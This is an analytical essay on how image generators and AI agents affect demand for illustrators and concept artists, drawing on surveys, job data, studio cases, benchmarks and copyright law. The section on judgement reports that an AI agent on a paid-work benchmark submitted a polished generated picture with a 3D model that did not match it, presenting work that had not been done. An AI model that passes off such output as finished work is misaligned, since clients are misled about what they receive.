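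Measuring job losses from the release of ChatGPT also makes the case against AI look stronger than it is. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Picture this*, employment in film production peaked at 289,000 in October 2022, after a strong recovery from the pandemic, and has recently been about 100,000 lower. ChatGPT came out a month after that peak, so any count that starts there will show a steep fall, whatever caused it. The bureau says strikes from 2023 onwards contributed. Axios (2026) also cites the end of the streaming boom, production moving abroad and companies reversing a burst of hiring after the pandemic.

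Politano's best evidence for some effect of AI is that every branch of the digital arts is losing jobs while in-person entertainment grows. But theatres and concert halls had more jobs to recover after the pandemic, and viewers have been moving from studio productions to social media. Together, these would produce the same pattern even without AI.

Otis College's *Creative Disruption* (2026) concludes that AI is not responsible for similar losses in California, the opposite of Futurism's conclusion. The state's creative economy lost about 114,000 jobs, or 14 per cent, between late 2022 and 2025. Researchers at Otis, an art and design college in Los Angeles, used shift-share analysis, which splits a change in employment into a part that follows the national economy, a part that follows the same industries nationwide, and a remainder specific to the state. They attributed about half the loss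 to industry trends and half to California, where costs are high.

Shift-share analysis can't support that conclusion for the half of the losses attributed to industry trends, because it would count any creative jobs lost to AI nationwide as part of those trends. For the half specific to California, the researchers checked whether the sectors most exposed to AI had done worst compared with the rest of the country, and they hadn't.

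Their other main evidence is that California's most exposed creative occupations gained jobs after 2022. But that group includes software developers, who far outnumber illustrators and whose pay and prospects depend on quite different things.

Otis does identify a cause that matters to illustrators. Advertisers have moved spending from television, radio and print to digital and streaming platforms, where they use shorter and cheaper formats. An illustrator who drew magazine advertisements could lose a client for this reason, then see a generated picture in the client's next online campaign and blame the software. She can't know whether the client would have hired her if the software hadn't existed. The British association's own report warns against blaming AI for all of illustrators' difficulties, given the weak economy and years of squeezed creative budgets.

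### Job postings

Job postings respond faster than employment because a firm can stop hiring without dismissing anyone. Bloomberry analysed nearly 180 million postings worldwide, taken from company websites between January 2023 and October 2025. Postings for computer graphic artists, a group that includes 3D artists and visual effects artists, fell by 33 per cent in 2025, compared with 8 per cent for all jobs. They had already fallen by 12 per cent in 2024, making the two-year decline about 40 per cent.

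Postings for graphic designers and creative directors held up much better. Bloomberry argues that AI replaces people who produce images and spares those who interpret clients' wishes or decide what to make. That may be right, but film and game companies, which employ many 3D and effects artists, were cutting back for other reasons. A steep fall in postings is also poor evidence that AI is the cause. Postings for corporate compliance specialists fell by 29 per cent, which Bloomberry attributes to weaker enforcement of regulations.

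Adobe reported an 8 per cent rise in American creative job postings from September 2025 to April 2026, but it changed data sources between those dates, which is a bigger problem than its interest in the result. The September figure comes from the job site Indeed and two portfolio sites, Behance and Dribbble. Indeed then changed its policy, and Adobe took the April figure from Revelio Labs. The change of source alone could easily move the count by 8 per cent in either direction, so the rise is almost no evidence that demand grew.

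The same objection applies to Adobe's finding that the share of postings asking for AI skills rose from 10 to 15 per cent. Some of Adobe's interviews are more informative. Several creatives said they were making fewer social media images because clients now generate their own. That work was often freelance, and job postings don't record the loss of freelance work.

### How 46 per cent can lose work while the average barely moves

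Suppose 100 illustrators earned £20,000 each last year. This year, 46 of them lose commissions to image generators, with losses spread as the British association's respondents reported. Those 46 replace half of their lost income with other work. The other 54 earn £1,500 more each, from higher fees or extra orders.

| Illustrators | Lost to generators, each | Other extra work, each | Change in income, each | Change for the group |
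|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | £1,000 | £500 | −£500 | −£11,000 |
| 6 | £3,000 | £1,500 | −£1,500 | −£9,000 |
| 7 | £6,000 | £3,000 | −£3,000 | −£21,000 |
| 11 | £12,000 | £6,000 | −£6,000 | −£66,000 |
| 54 | None | £1,500 | +£1,500 | +£81,000 |
| All 100 | £214,000 in total | £188,000 in total | −£260 on average | −£26,000 |

In a hypothetical group of 100 illustrators, average income falls from £20,000 to £19,740, or 1.3 per cent. An official survey that included a few hundred illustrators could not distinguish that fall from zero. A questionnaire would correctly show that 46 per cent had lost work. Eleven of the 100 would be £6,000 a year poorer, or 30 per cent of their income.

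Without the extra work, the same losses would cut average earnings by almost 11 per cent, which official statistics would be much more likely to detect. If the illustrators' estimates of their losses are roughly right and typical of the profession, earnings can hold steady only if artists are replacing most of what they lose.

In a survey of British photographers reported by PetaPixel, 58 per cent said they had lost work to AI. Respondents also reported that their income had risen by 10 per cent in a year, even as commissions declined. The income figure covers only photographers who were still members and chose to answer.

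Illustrators seem to be doing worse. The Daily Cartoonist's *State of Illustration 2025* (2025) describes a survey of 1,500 illustrators worldwide in which income growth was already declining. In the worked example, 46 of 100 illustrators end the year with less money. In the British association's survey, more than half did, including some who had lost no work to an image generator.

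## Demand for concept artists inside game and film studios

Economists would call the demand for concept art in game studios derived demand, because it depends on demand for the games the art helps to make. A studio that cancels a game has no use for its concept art, even if the art is free. Concept artists can lose work because studios need fewer of them per game or because studios make fewer games. Both may have happened since 2023, and most of the figures people quote don't separate the two causes.

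Cheaper concept art does little to increase the number of games. If concept art takes 3 per cent of a game's budget and its price halves, the game costs 1.5 per cent less to make, and few publishers would approve another game on the strength of that. The economists Alfred Marshall and John Hicks worked out the general rule:

elasticity of demand for concept art = (1 − s) × σ + s × η

Here s is concept art's share of the budget, η is the price elasticity of demand for games, and σ measures how readily studios use more concept art relative to everything else when it gets relatively cheaper. With s at 0.03, σ at 0.4 and η at 2, the elasticity of demand for concept art is about 0.45. Halving the price would then raise the quantity of concept art by about 37 per cent and cut spending on it by about 32 per cent. Raising η to 5 lifts the elasticity only to 0.54. The rule assumes that game prices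 follow costs and that the prices of other inputs stay the same. Because concept art's share is so small, the result depends almost entirely on how much more of it studios want per game when its price falls.

### How a studio makes concept art

Wang, Lu and Ponsa Campanyà (2025) interviewed 12 professional designers from games, animation and art outsourcing firms for *AIdeation*, which describes the concept art process for environments. Environments usually take more concept work than characters or props.

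The art director or client provides a brief describing the project and the scene, with some reference pictures. The designer gathers more from Pinterest, portfolio sites and stock libraries. A main or "hero" reference sets the mood and overall shapes, and others, typically photographs, show how a roof or a machine is put together. Familiar subjects such as Japanese shrines are easy to research, but one designer who had to draw a Mayan ballcourt that was 80 per cent based on history found only fragmentary references.

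Designers next make rough sketches, often three to five versions of each environment for the director. Most of the designers interviewed had between half a day and a day to explore ideas. One reserved the afternoon for sketching, which left only the morning for research. Another had to propose three versions of an Aztec village, and they looked rather alike because the references did.

The designer then tidies up one to five ideas and shows them to the director, who chooses a direction or asks for more. After approval, the designer paints the finished version, including the materials and small details that modellers or set builders will need.

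Characters and props usually also need a turnaround sheet, which shows the same design from the front, side and back at one scale. The modeller loads these views into 3D software and builds over them. If a character's belt sits higher in the side view than in the front, the modeller has to guess which is right or send the sheet back.

### Which steps go to the software

Studios mostly use image generators at the start of the design process. All 12 designers had tried them, and nine had made them part of their work. Six mainly used them to picture an idea they already had, and only three used them to look for ideas. Several complained that the results looked much the same, which makes the tools much less useful for exploring ideas.

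Designers were warier of using generated pictures as references, because a picture of a roof that couldn't stand up would mislead everyone who later worked from it. One said the pictures were useful only for mood, since the details were "often a complete mess". Another tried to change the style of one building and got a whole new picture. That complaint is out of date, because Wang and colleagues interviewed the designers before OpenAI and Google released their 2025 and 2026 editing tools. A roof that looks plausible but couldn't stand up is harder for a buyer to spot, and is probably still a problem.

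Artists still make most finished designs and turnarounds. *Generative AI in Game Development* (2025), a review of earlier studies, includes interviews with three Austrian experts who found the tools helpful for first ideas but couldn't use the results in production without extensive reworking. Generators can now keep a character consistent between pictures, so turnarounds may be the next work artists lose.

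Many studios also treat generated pictures that players see differently from those they don't. An audio director in New York told the Game Developers Conference (GDC), a yearly event that surveys game workers, that nothing generated reaches players. A solo developer in Washington State used AI to keep up with competitors but refused to put any of its output in the game. Keeping generated work out of the finished game protects texture artists but not concept artists, because studios can still generate art that players don't see.

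### What the GDC surveys found

In GDC's *2026 State of the Game Industry*, published in January 2026, 36 per cent of over 2,300 respondents used generative AI in their jobs. The rate was 30 per cent at game studios and 58 per cent at publishers, support firms and marketing agencies. It was also 58 per cent among business staff, and was higher among upper managers (47 per cent) than among those below them (29 per cent). GDC gave no separate rate for visual artists.

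Among respondents who used the tools, 81 per cent used them for research or brainstorming and 19 per cent to generate assets, the pictures, models and sounds that make up a game. About 16 per cent of respondents worked at companies that banned the tools altogether, and 6 per cent at companies that required them. A senior artist in Ukraine said AI was theft and added, "I have to use it, otherwise I'm gonna get fired."

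GDC ran the survey again later that year, with more than 2,600 respondents. According to IT之家's *GDC调查：40%游戏产业从业者在使用AI，55%对其持批评态度* (2026), 40 per cent now used generative AI at work, and 70 per cent did in studios that make only mobile games. Only 22 per cent of all users, or about 9 per cent of respondents, used it to make concept art or work out visual ideas.

The people in that 9 per cent aren't necessarily artists. A game designer who can't draw may generate a picture of a swamp for a meeting instead of asking the concept team for a sketch. The team then loses a request even though no concept artist used the software. GDC's figures can't show how often this happens, but it may matter more than whether artists use the tools themselves. In *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, 88 per cent of the artists never used image generators in their work.

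The four-point rise in use is only slightly bigger than the margin of error, and the sample had changed. GDC's Beth Elderkin told Takahashi (2026), in *GDC survey captures changing game professional views of AI adoption*, that the new survey reached 69 countries to try to get a more global picture, because people in Asia hold different views from those in North America and Europe.

Opinions have moved much further than use:

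| Effect of generative AI on the industry | 2025 | January 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 30% | 52% | 55% |
| Mixed | 51% | 30% | 35% |
| Positive | 13% | 7% | 8% |

In 2024 only 18 per cent of respondents had chosen "negative". The 2025 edition surveyed over 3,000 developers, according to Lenovo's *GDC 2025 State of the Game Industry Report*. For the January 2026 edition, GDC included more marketers, investors and support staff and warned against comparing years. The new groups probably didn't cause the rise in negative answers, since business staff and executives viewed AI more favourably than developers did. Among the larger groups, visual and technical artists were the most negative, at 64 per cent.

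Studio leaders report a much higher figure for AI use. In a research firm's confidential interviews with 101 of them, 94 per cent said their studios used AI, according to VGC's *Report finds that 94% of studios use AI* (2026). More than half also said it wasn't deeply embedded in production. The two figures are compatible because a studio of 300 people counts as a user even if only three of them use AI.

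### Larian: tried, defended, dropped

Larian, the Belgian studio behind Baldur's Gate 3, made the best-documented decision about concept art. In December 2025 Bloomberg interviewed its chief executive, Swen Vincke, about a new game, Divinity. The article said the studio used AI tools for tasks such as exploring ideas, filling out presentations and writing placeholder text. It also listed "develop concept art", according to PC Gamer, and many fans were angry.

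Vincke disputed the wording. He had told Bloomberg that the studio used the tools "to explore things", and said he hadn't claimed that the tools developed concept art, which was the artists' job. Larian had 72 artists, including 23 concept artists, and was hiring more, according to VGC's *Larian backtracks on AI use for Divinity concept art and writing*.

The distinction is real but hard to enforce. Suppose a designer generates twenty images of flooded temples, likes the staircase in one, and paints a temple with that staircase. Vincke would presumably call that exploring, while an angry fan would say the software designed the staircase.

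In a Reddit question-and-answer session on 9 January 2026, Vincke gave up the argument. He promised that Divinity would contain no generated art and that the studio would "refrain from using genAI tools during concept art development", so that nobody could dispute where the art came from (GamesRadar+, *Baldur's Gate 3 director u-turns on the use of AI art*). *Larian will not use AI for Divinity concept art* (Kicevski, 2026) reports that the studio continued testing generative AI in other departments, using only data it owns.

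Larian dropped the tools because its customers objected. Nothing in Vincke's statements suggests that the tools had failed, or that they had saved much. A studio that expected to save half its concept budget might have put up with a month of criticism on Reddit. Players cared even though they would never see the images. Some unions take the same view. IWGB Game Workers' *On Generative AI Usage in the Games Industry*, a manifesto by game workers' groups in Britain, Ireland, Spain and Italy, explicitly covers early concept art and reference material.

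Larian is free to listen to players after a very successful game. Smaller or less popular studios have less freedom, and an outsourcing firm may never hear from players at all.

### Chinese game art in 2023 and since

Studios also buy art from outside firms and freelancers, and the earliest reports of large losses came from this trade in China. In 2023 the news site Rest of World reported that illustrator jobs in the Chinese games industry had fallen by about 70 per cent. Amber Yu, a freelancer who used to earn between $430 and $1,000 for each game poster, had lost many of those jobs. Game World Observer's *Number of game illustrator jobs in China is down 70%* reported that Tencent and other developers were using Midjourney and Stable Diffusion for characters, backgrounds and promotional pictures.

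The 70 per cent fall does not measure what image generators do to artists, though people still cite it that way. The tools had been on the market for less than a year at the time, and China's 2021 freeze on licensing new games had put thousands of games companies out of business, as Futurism noted. Kotaku's *Fans Are Already Revolting Against AI* also attributes the fall to both AI and regulation. The figure comes from journalism, without a comparison group, and nobody has worked out how much of the fall each cause explains. Yu's losses are also a poor guide to what happened to concept art, because posters are finished illustrations for the public.

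Firms were pushing AI tools hard. Fortune (2023) described game studios that made managers study machine learning and offered employees $7,000 bounties. One Chinese artist said she needed to earn a living and planned to train an AI on her own pictures.

What happened next is poorly documented. Chinese players criticised Tencent, NetEase and HoYoverse for games that felt cheaply made, but there seems to be no later count of illustrator jobs to compare with the 70 per cent figure. GDC's surveys can't provide one, because only about 1 per cent of its January 2026 respondents lived in China. Outsourced concept art has at least survived elsewhere in the region. One of the art directors who advised Wang and colleagues at National Taiwan University ran a team of 40 concept designers at an outsourcing studio.

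### Film and animation

The Animation Guild, a union that represents animation workers in Los Angeles, set up an AI task force in April 2023. With the Concept Art Association and two other groups, it commissioned *Future Unscripted* (2024), for which CVL Economics surveyed 300 executives and managers across six entertainment industries in late 2023.

CVL forecast that by 2026 AI would disrupt 118,500 American jobs in film, television and animation (21.4 per cent) and 52,400 in games (13.4 per cent). Of the games managers, 40 per cent expected AI to play a larger part in concept art and visual development, and 55 per cent in 3D modelling. About a third of the film managers expected 3D modellers to lose jobs, but only 15 per cent expected illustrators to.

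Even in 2026, the forecast is almost impossible to check. CVL counted a job as disrupted if AI would consolidate, replace or eliminate it, so it counted both the artist who leaves and the colleague who takes over the tasks. The numbers come from managers' expectations in a year of strikes. Three-quarters of the managers also said AI had already helped to eliminate, reduce or merge jobs in their division, though only a quarter of the businesses had a generative AI programme. Some managers may have meant tools staff used informally, and others may have been describing cuts they planned to make anyway.

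In a March 2024 survey of the Guild's members, 67 per cent did not look favourably on generative AI at work and 61 per cent were extremely concerned about their job prospects, according to Animation Magazine. A 2025 report by the entertainment data firm Luminate, also covered by the magazine, singled out concept artists as having already lost work traceable to image generators. Most big studios and effects houses restricted the tools on client projects for legal reasons, the report found. But AI art had already appeared in pre-production, where concept artists do most of their work, according to a passage the magazine quotes.

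### Layoffs that AI didn't cause

Games companies hired heavily during the pandemic, when people stayed at home and played more, and have been cutting staff ever since. In January 2026, 28 per cent of respondents to GDC's survey had lost a job in the previous two years. By November the share was 34 per cent, according to GamesRadar+'s *34% of game devs were laid off in the past 2 years*. Film has contracted too. Production stopped for much of 2023, and American commissioning of new films and television fell below its level during the pandemic shutdown, according to CVL Economics.

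GDC asked people affected by layoffs which reasons their companies had given, with up to three answers each:

| Reason the company gave | Share |
|---|---|
| Restructuring | 43% |
| Budget cuts | 38% |
| Market conditions | 38% |
| Cancelled project | 32% |
| Change of strategy | 31% |
| Automation or AI | 6% |

Companies cited cancelled projects five times as often as AI when explaining layoffs, and a cancelled project directly reduces a studio's need for artists. These explanations may be unreliable, because companies choose what to tell the people they dismiss, and "restructuring" can cover almost any cause. But layoffs also fell hardest on game designers and writers, 20 per cent of whom had lost a job within a year. If image generators were the main cause, visual artists should have had the highest layoff rate.

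Artists can also lose jobs because investors move money into AI. A senior programmer in India blamed layoffs partly on investors who wanted their money back quickly to put it into generative AI. An artist whose studio closes for that reason has in a sense lost work to AI, but changing how studios make concept art would not have saved her job.

The two causes are hard to separate at Ubisoft, the French publisher of Assassin's Creed. In November 2026 it announced a generative AI subsidiary called Motherbrain, along with 166 more layoffs (Shanklin, 2026, *Ubisoft lays off 166 more workers, opens a generative AI studio*). Its workforce had shrunk by 5,200 in four years (Kerr, 2026, *Ubisoft forms dedicated generative AI subsidiary Motherbrain*), and Kerr left readers to decide whether the facts were related. The new subsidiary can't have caused cuts that came before it, though Ubisoft may well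 have been counting on such tools when it decided how many people to replace. The 5,200 also covers every kind of job, from testers to accountants.

### Fewer artists, or more exploration?

People who agree about all of this still disagree about how it will affect demand for artists. Some expect studios to need fewer artists for each game if exploring ideas takes less time. Others expect studios to use the time saved to explore more ideas or start more projects, which would keep their artists busy.

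Suppose a game has 200 environments, each of which takes one day to explore and two to finish, and an artist works 200 days a year.

| | Days per environment | Environments | Artists needed for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before image generators | 3 | 200 | 3 |
| Exploring takes half as long | 2.5 | 200 | 2.5 |
| The same, but the studio explores twice as many ideas | 3 | 200 | 3 |
| The same as the second row, with 20% more environments | 2.5 | 240 | 3 |
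| Exploring and finishing both take half as long | 1.5 | 200 | 1.5 |

In this example, a tool that only speeds up exploration eliminates at most half a job out of three, and a modest increase in the number of ideas the studio wants would restore it. If the tool also speeds up finishing, the studio would have to double its output to keep all three artists.

Studios have reasons to explore more designs. If a modeller takes fifteen days to build a castle and the director rejects one castle in five, rejections waste an average of three days per castle. An extra day of concept work per castle that halved the rejections would save a day and a half of modelling. Designers who get half a day to come up with five ideas are probably not giving directors as much choice as the directors want.

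Wang and colleagues tested something close to this with a tool that turns a brief into eight varied pictures and links each element to real references, which avoids the problem of invented roofs. Sixteen designers found it better than their usual methods for producing a range of ideas. Eight designers in four studios then used it for a week on commercial projects. All four studios reported more creative work, three reported better efficiency and quality, and two kept the tool. This supports the claim that studios value extra exploration, though a week is too short to show whether they would keep as many artists. Larian was hiring concept artists while it still used generators, so a studio that is doing well can do both.

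Some of the evidence for the gloomier prediction comes from deadlines. Among the professional visual artists in the workplace survey, 33 per cent said they now had to finish tasks faster, and 65 per cent saw no change. A client who wanted more exploration would keep the same deadline and ask for more ideas, so the shorter deadlines suggest that some clients want the work sooner instead. They are also asking for faster work from artists, most of whom don't use the software. One respondent, who worked as an art director, concept artist and 3D artist, reported being fired.

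More projects may not create much paid concept work either. Generators make it easier to start a game, but mainly for people who wouldn't have hired a concept artist. A German solo developer told GDC that anything too big for one person and a few freelancers was "up for grabs for AI", and that not making the game would be worse.

CVL concluded that entry-level jobs, where people learn the trade, were the most at risk. But juniors would be struggling even without image generators, because they now compete with experienced people who have lost their jobs. In a GDC survey of 105 teachers, 87 per cent said the state of the industry had already hurt their students' chances of finding work or that they expected it to.

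The evidence for fewer artists per project is stronger for outsourced and junior work than for established staff at large studios, but nobody has measured the change directly. A researcher could start by counting the concept artists credited in each game and comparing that number with another group, such as animators, before and after 2022. Credits omit some outsourced artists, though, and because games take years to make, many released in 2026 had their look settled before image generators worked well.

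## Which tasks stay with specialists, and why

An illustrator charges one fee for several tasks. She works out what the client needs from the brief, invents a picture, renders it (turns the idea into a finished image) and revises it exactly as asked. In a series, she keeps the characters looking the same. She also makes sure that nobody else owns any part of the picture, and takes responsibility for any mistakes. Image generators took over rendering first, and as of the end of 2026 they also do much of the inventing and revising. Her income now depends on whether clients will pay for the remaining tasks and how many other people can do them.

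### What happens to the fee when one task gets cheap

For example, an illustrator who charges £700 for a book cover that takes 14 hours would earn £50 an hour, which is the typical British day rate if a day is seven hours. She spends two hours on the brief and emails, three on sketches, six on rendering, two on revisions and one on checks. With an image generator, rendering takes one hour, but checks take two because she has to make sure the software hasn't reproduced somebody else's character. The cover now takes ten hours, and there are several possible outcomes for her fee.

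| | Before | Few people can do the other tasks | Many people can do them | Client does them and buys only a repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours per cover | 14 | 10 | 10 | 3.5 |
| Fee | £700 | £600 | £300 | £175 |
| Pay per hour | £50 | £60 | £30 | £50 |
| Covers needed to earn £2,100 | 3 | 3.5 | 7 | 12 |

The effect on illustrators depends mostly on how hard the automated task was to learn. Rendering takes years to learn, which kept out people who had good ideas but couldn't paint. Once software does the rendering, those people can sell covers too, and they push down the price of reading briefs and inventing pictures even if the software does neither well. If software had only taken over drudgery, such as cutting a figure out of its background, it would have let in few new rivals and left illustrators more time for harder work. In the Upwork data, strong image workers lost at least as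 much as weak ones, which fits the case of many new competitors better than the case of few.

Automation can also make the remaining tasks more valuable, because one serious fault can ruin a picture. Leave aside answering for the result, and let each p be the chance that one of the other six tasks goes right:

chance that the picture is usable = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

If a usable picture requires six tasks to go right, and five of them each go right 80 per cent of the time, a specialist who raises the sixth from 50 to 95 per cent adds about 15 percentage points to the chance of success. If software raises the other five to 99 per cent, the same specialist adds about 43 points, which makes her nearly three times as valuable to the client until the software also gets good at the sixth task. The assumption that every task must go right is too strict for a café menu, where a few faults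 are acceptable, but about right for the cover of a historical novel, where the wrong uniform can make the picture unusable.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, reported that clients were combining tasks in new ways and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. Because both budgets and hours were larger, hourly pay may not be better. Projects that mention AI may also be larger simply because many of them involve building software.

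### AI agents on paid design jobs

An AI agent is a program that plans and carries out a job in several steps, opening files and using other software. The best test of agents on design work is the Remote Labor Index, which consists of jobs that freelancers had already been paid to do. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the organisers collected projects from 358 Upwork freelancers and kept 240 of them, including 3D modelling, architecture, graphic design, video and audio. The average project had taken a person 28.9 hours and cost $633, while the median took 11.5 hours and cost $200.

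Each agent gets the client's brief and files. Human judges then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The agent's score is the share of projects that pass.

*Remote Labor Index* (2025) reported that the best AI agent passed 2.5 per cent of the benchmark's projects. By mid-2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*), scored 41.3 per cent, against 21.3 for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and 20.8 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2*). The best score therefore rose about sixteenfold in a little over a year, so the 2.5 per cent figure is badly out of date as reassurance for illustrators.

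The scores cover the whole mix of work, so they don't show how exposed illustrators are. Illustrators are probably more exposed than the average freelancer on the index, because the early successes included logos and advertisements. But the organisers left out projects that need direct contact with the client, so the index doesn't test whether agents can respond to vague requests for changes. Brand and Burnham (2026) warn in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in such tests are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score wouldn't mean that software could do a whole profession.

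Agents also cost far more than a generated picture, which costs a few cents. The organisers allowed up to $150 a project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models. A client who spends close to $150 on a job that a freelancer would do for $200 saves little and still has to check whether the result is good.

### Consistency and exact control

In 2022 and 2023, clients usually hired illustrators because image generators couldn't draw the same character twice, spell a word on a sign or change one part of a picture without altering the rest. Those limits have mostly gone. A client can now upload a character, ask for a new pose and then correct a sleeve.

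Inconsistency was also a less common problem than poor quality or unfinished work. Among the failed projects in the first round of the index, 45.6 per cent were of poor quality, 35.7 per cent had missing or unfinished work, and 14.8 per cent had inconsistencies, such as a house whose design changed between views (some projects failed in more than one way). Agents can also avoid inconsistency by building a 3D model and taking every picture from it, so that a character's belt, for example, stays at the same height in every view.

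One of the index's projects tests exact control well. A client wanted an engagement ring redrawn with a marquise-cut (pointed oval) stone instead of a rectangular emerald-cut one, plus a new 3D model and realistic images in rose and yellow gold. Fable 5 did much better than earlier models, but the prongs that hold the stone were crudely rounded, and the Center for AI Safety judged the result unprofessional. A jeweller would notice the flaw at once, though it wouldn't matter to someone illustrating a blog post about engagements.

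Specialists therefore keep the work in which small errors are expensive, such as product drawings, technical illustration and pictures that somebody will build from. This market is much smaller than "anything with a recurring character". Being able to sketch also lets specialists get more out of the new editing tools than people who can only type, because it is easy to draw exactly where a shoulder should go but hard to describe it in words.

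### Judgement

Clients also hire specialists to judge whether a picture is right, and agents are still weak at this. One project on the index asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, along with a crude, untextured 3D model that looked nothing like it. A client who looked only at the picture would have paid without knowing that nobody had designed the bathroom it showed.

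The Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human judges with an agent that opened and assessed the files. The researchers calibrated the agent on older models, but it then passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human judges had passed 6.25 per cent. Even if the agent caught every good project, at least 65 per cent of those it passed were not good enough. A client who can't judge the work therefore gets little help from using a second program to check it.

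Models have also fallen short in other tests of judgement. Epoch AI, a research group, gave leading models its own staff's tasks, including graphic design, and marked the results as it would an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. Asked for a graphic in the house style and given many examples, Fable 5.1 crammed in far too much information, while a staff designer made a clean, simple chart. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a repeat of the exercise in November with six models, including the two newest, none of which met the standard for employees. But simple pictures with a clear right answer are automated first. The researchers had already dropped a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try,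 and Epoch now partly automates that step.

Charts aren't illustrations, but both depend on knowing what to leave out. That judgement is also hard to sell, because a client with a poor eye doesn't see what is wrong with a cluttered version and won't pay someone to fix it. Siddiq and Zhang found that Upwork clients in the occupations most exposed to AI rely less on the profiles and ratings that used to signal judgement. Demand in those occupations also fell by about 7 per cent, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026). Buyers may now need judgement more but pay less for it.

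Illustrators also take responsibility for the result, which is a separate service from drawing. If an illustrator draws the wrong uniform, she will redraw it by Friday, which is valuable to a publisher with a printing slot booked. Her promise that the picture infringes nobody's rights is worth less, because someone who earns £12,500 a year couldn't pay a large claim. Some software companies, including Adobe, offer business customers cover against copyright claims and have much more money to pay them.

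### A known personal style

Illustrators have long told beginners to develop a recognisable style so that clients can't replace them with someone cheaper. Image generators weaken this advice, because a user can upload a few of an artist's pictures and ask for another in the same style. American copyright law protects particular pictures but not a style, so the artist often has no claim unless the result is too similar to one of her works or the software firm broke the law by copying her work for training.

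The law stops a publisher from putting an illustrator's name on a picture she didn't make, so a style helps her most when the client wants her name as well as the look. An author may want to announce a cover by an artist her readers already follow, and a festival may sell posters because of who drew them. A company that wants "something in that flat, grainy style" for its annual report doesn't need the name. Most commercial art carries no credit that the public notices, so this protects a small number of well-known illustrators.

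### Copyright that a client can own

American copyright covers only what a person authored. In January 2025 the US Copyright Office concluded that written instructions alone, however detailed, don't make the user the author of a generated picture, because they give the user too little control over the result. A person can hold copyright in her changes to a generated picture if they are creative enough, or in an original arrangement of several pictures. If she uploads her own drawing, she keeps her rights in whatever part of it remains visible in the result. In March 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the office's refusal to register a picture whose applicant had named a machine as the only author, and a year later the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

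Neither decision settled how much control is enough for copyright. Jason Allen, an artist in Colorado, says he wrote at least 624 prompts to make one prize-winning picture with Midjourney, and he sued in 2024 after the Copyright Office refused to register it. The Beijing Internet Court was more generous in 2023, when it recognised copyright in a generated picture because the user had made enough choices in producing it.

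A game studio that ships a generated hero unaltered may be unable to stop a rival from copying him, but it could still sue over the game's name and logo, which trademark law protects, and over the code, music and dialogue that people wrote. If a person sculpts the hero from generated concept art, the studio owns what the sculptor added, but possibly not the design features that came from the software. Owners of American works must also register their copyright before suing for infringement, and the application must disclose any generated material that is more than trivial.

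Whether the risk of copying justifies an artist's fee depends on how much a copy would cost the studio. Suppose a studio saves £20,000 by generating a character, but there is a 2 per cent chance that a copycat does £2 million of damage. The expected loss is £40,000, twice the saving, so the studio would do better to hire an artist. For a poster displayed for a week, the expected loss is practically nothing.

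Hiring an artist secures a copyright only if the artist does the drawing. A freelancer who secretly generates the picture has no copyright to sell, whatever the contract promises, so a careful studio will ask for sketches and layered working files. The law doesn't require the studio to commission the whole picture. A staff artist could redesign the parts worth protecting, and the studio could generate the background. Copyright is therefore a strong reason to pay for drawing on a few valuable pictures, but hardly any reason on the rest.

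### Whether buyers prefer human work

In surveys, most people say they value human work more. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 per cent of respondents said they would pay more for creative work made by people, but saying so did not require them to spend any money.

Researchers get better evidence by showing everyone the same picture and telling only some viewers that AI made it, so any difference in the ratings comes from the label. PsyPost's *AI art fails to trigger the same empathy as human works* describes five such experiments with more than 1,500 people, in which viewers felt less empathy when they believed that AI had made the picture. In one experiment, research assistants approached visitors at two large American art museums and showed them paintings of miners, garment workers and survivors of natural disasters, all generated by AI regardless of what the visitors were told.

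PsyPost's *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive* reports that labeling a work as AI-made had a moderate negative effect on how profound and creative viewers found it, and a small negative effect on how beautiful they found it and how much they liked it. Psychologists usually call a gap of about half a standard deviation moderate and a fifth small. By that convention, a viewer who sees a picture labeled as human-made will rate it as more profound than a viewer who sees it labeled as AI-made about 64 times in 100, and as more beautiful about 56 times in 100. If the label had no effect, both figures would be 50.

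People's ratings of a work don't show whether they would buy it. Abel and Johnson had 654 Americans read a short story, which some of them believed AI had written. Almost 40 per cent said afterwards that they would have paid less for a story by AI. But readers who saw the AI label spent no less time on the story, and Abel and Johnson warn that the bias people profess may be a poor guide to what they will pay for human work. The study tested fiction, but I know of no reason why the same gap between what people say and what they do wouldn't apply to pictures.

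The experiment closest to commercial art points to an even smaller effect. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same news article with either an agency photograph, with or without a credit, or a matching AI-generated image, with or without a label. Demand for the outlet's newsletter changed little on average, and many readers couldn't recall afterwards where the image had come from. If the researchers split people evenly, each version had about 700 readers, so the experiment could have missed a difference of four or five percentage points, but not a large one.

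Readers in that experiment wanted the news, and the picture was incidental. The same is true of beer labels and probably of most book covers. In the museum, people came only to see the pictures, and a fan who commissions a portrait of her character is paying only for the picture. Human-made pictures should therefore keep a premium where the final consumer buys the picture itself. Organised fans can create a backlash elsewhere, as Larian found, but most products don't have fans like that.

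People also have to know, or guess, who made a picture. The subtitle of *Beauty Is Human* (2026) is *When People Love AI-Generated Art, They Think a Human Made It*. Its review of earlier work notes that label experiments tell people what to believe, so they can't show how viewers decide when there is no label. If viewers assume that anything they like is human-made, they won't think less of a good generated cover unless somebody reveals that it was generated.

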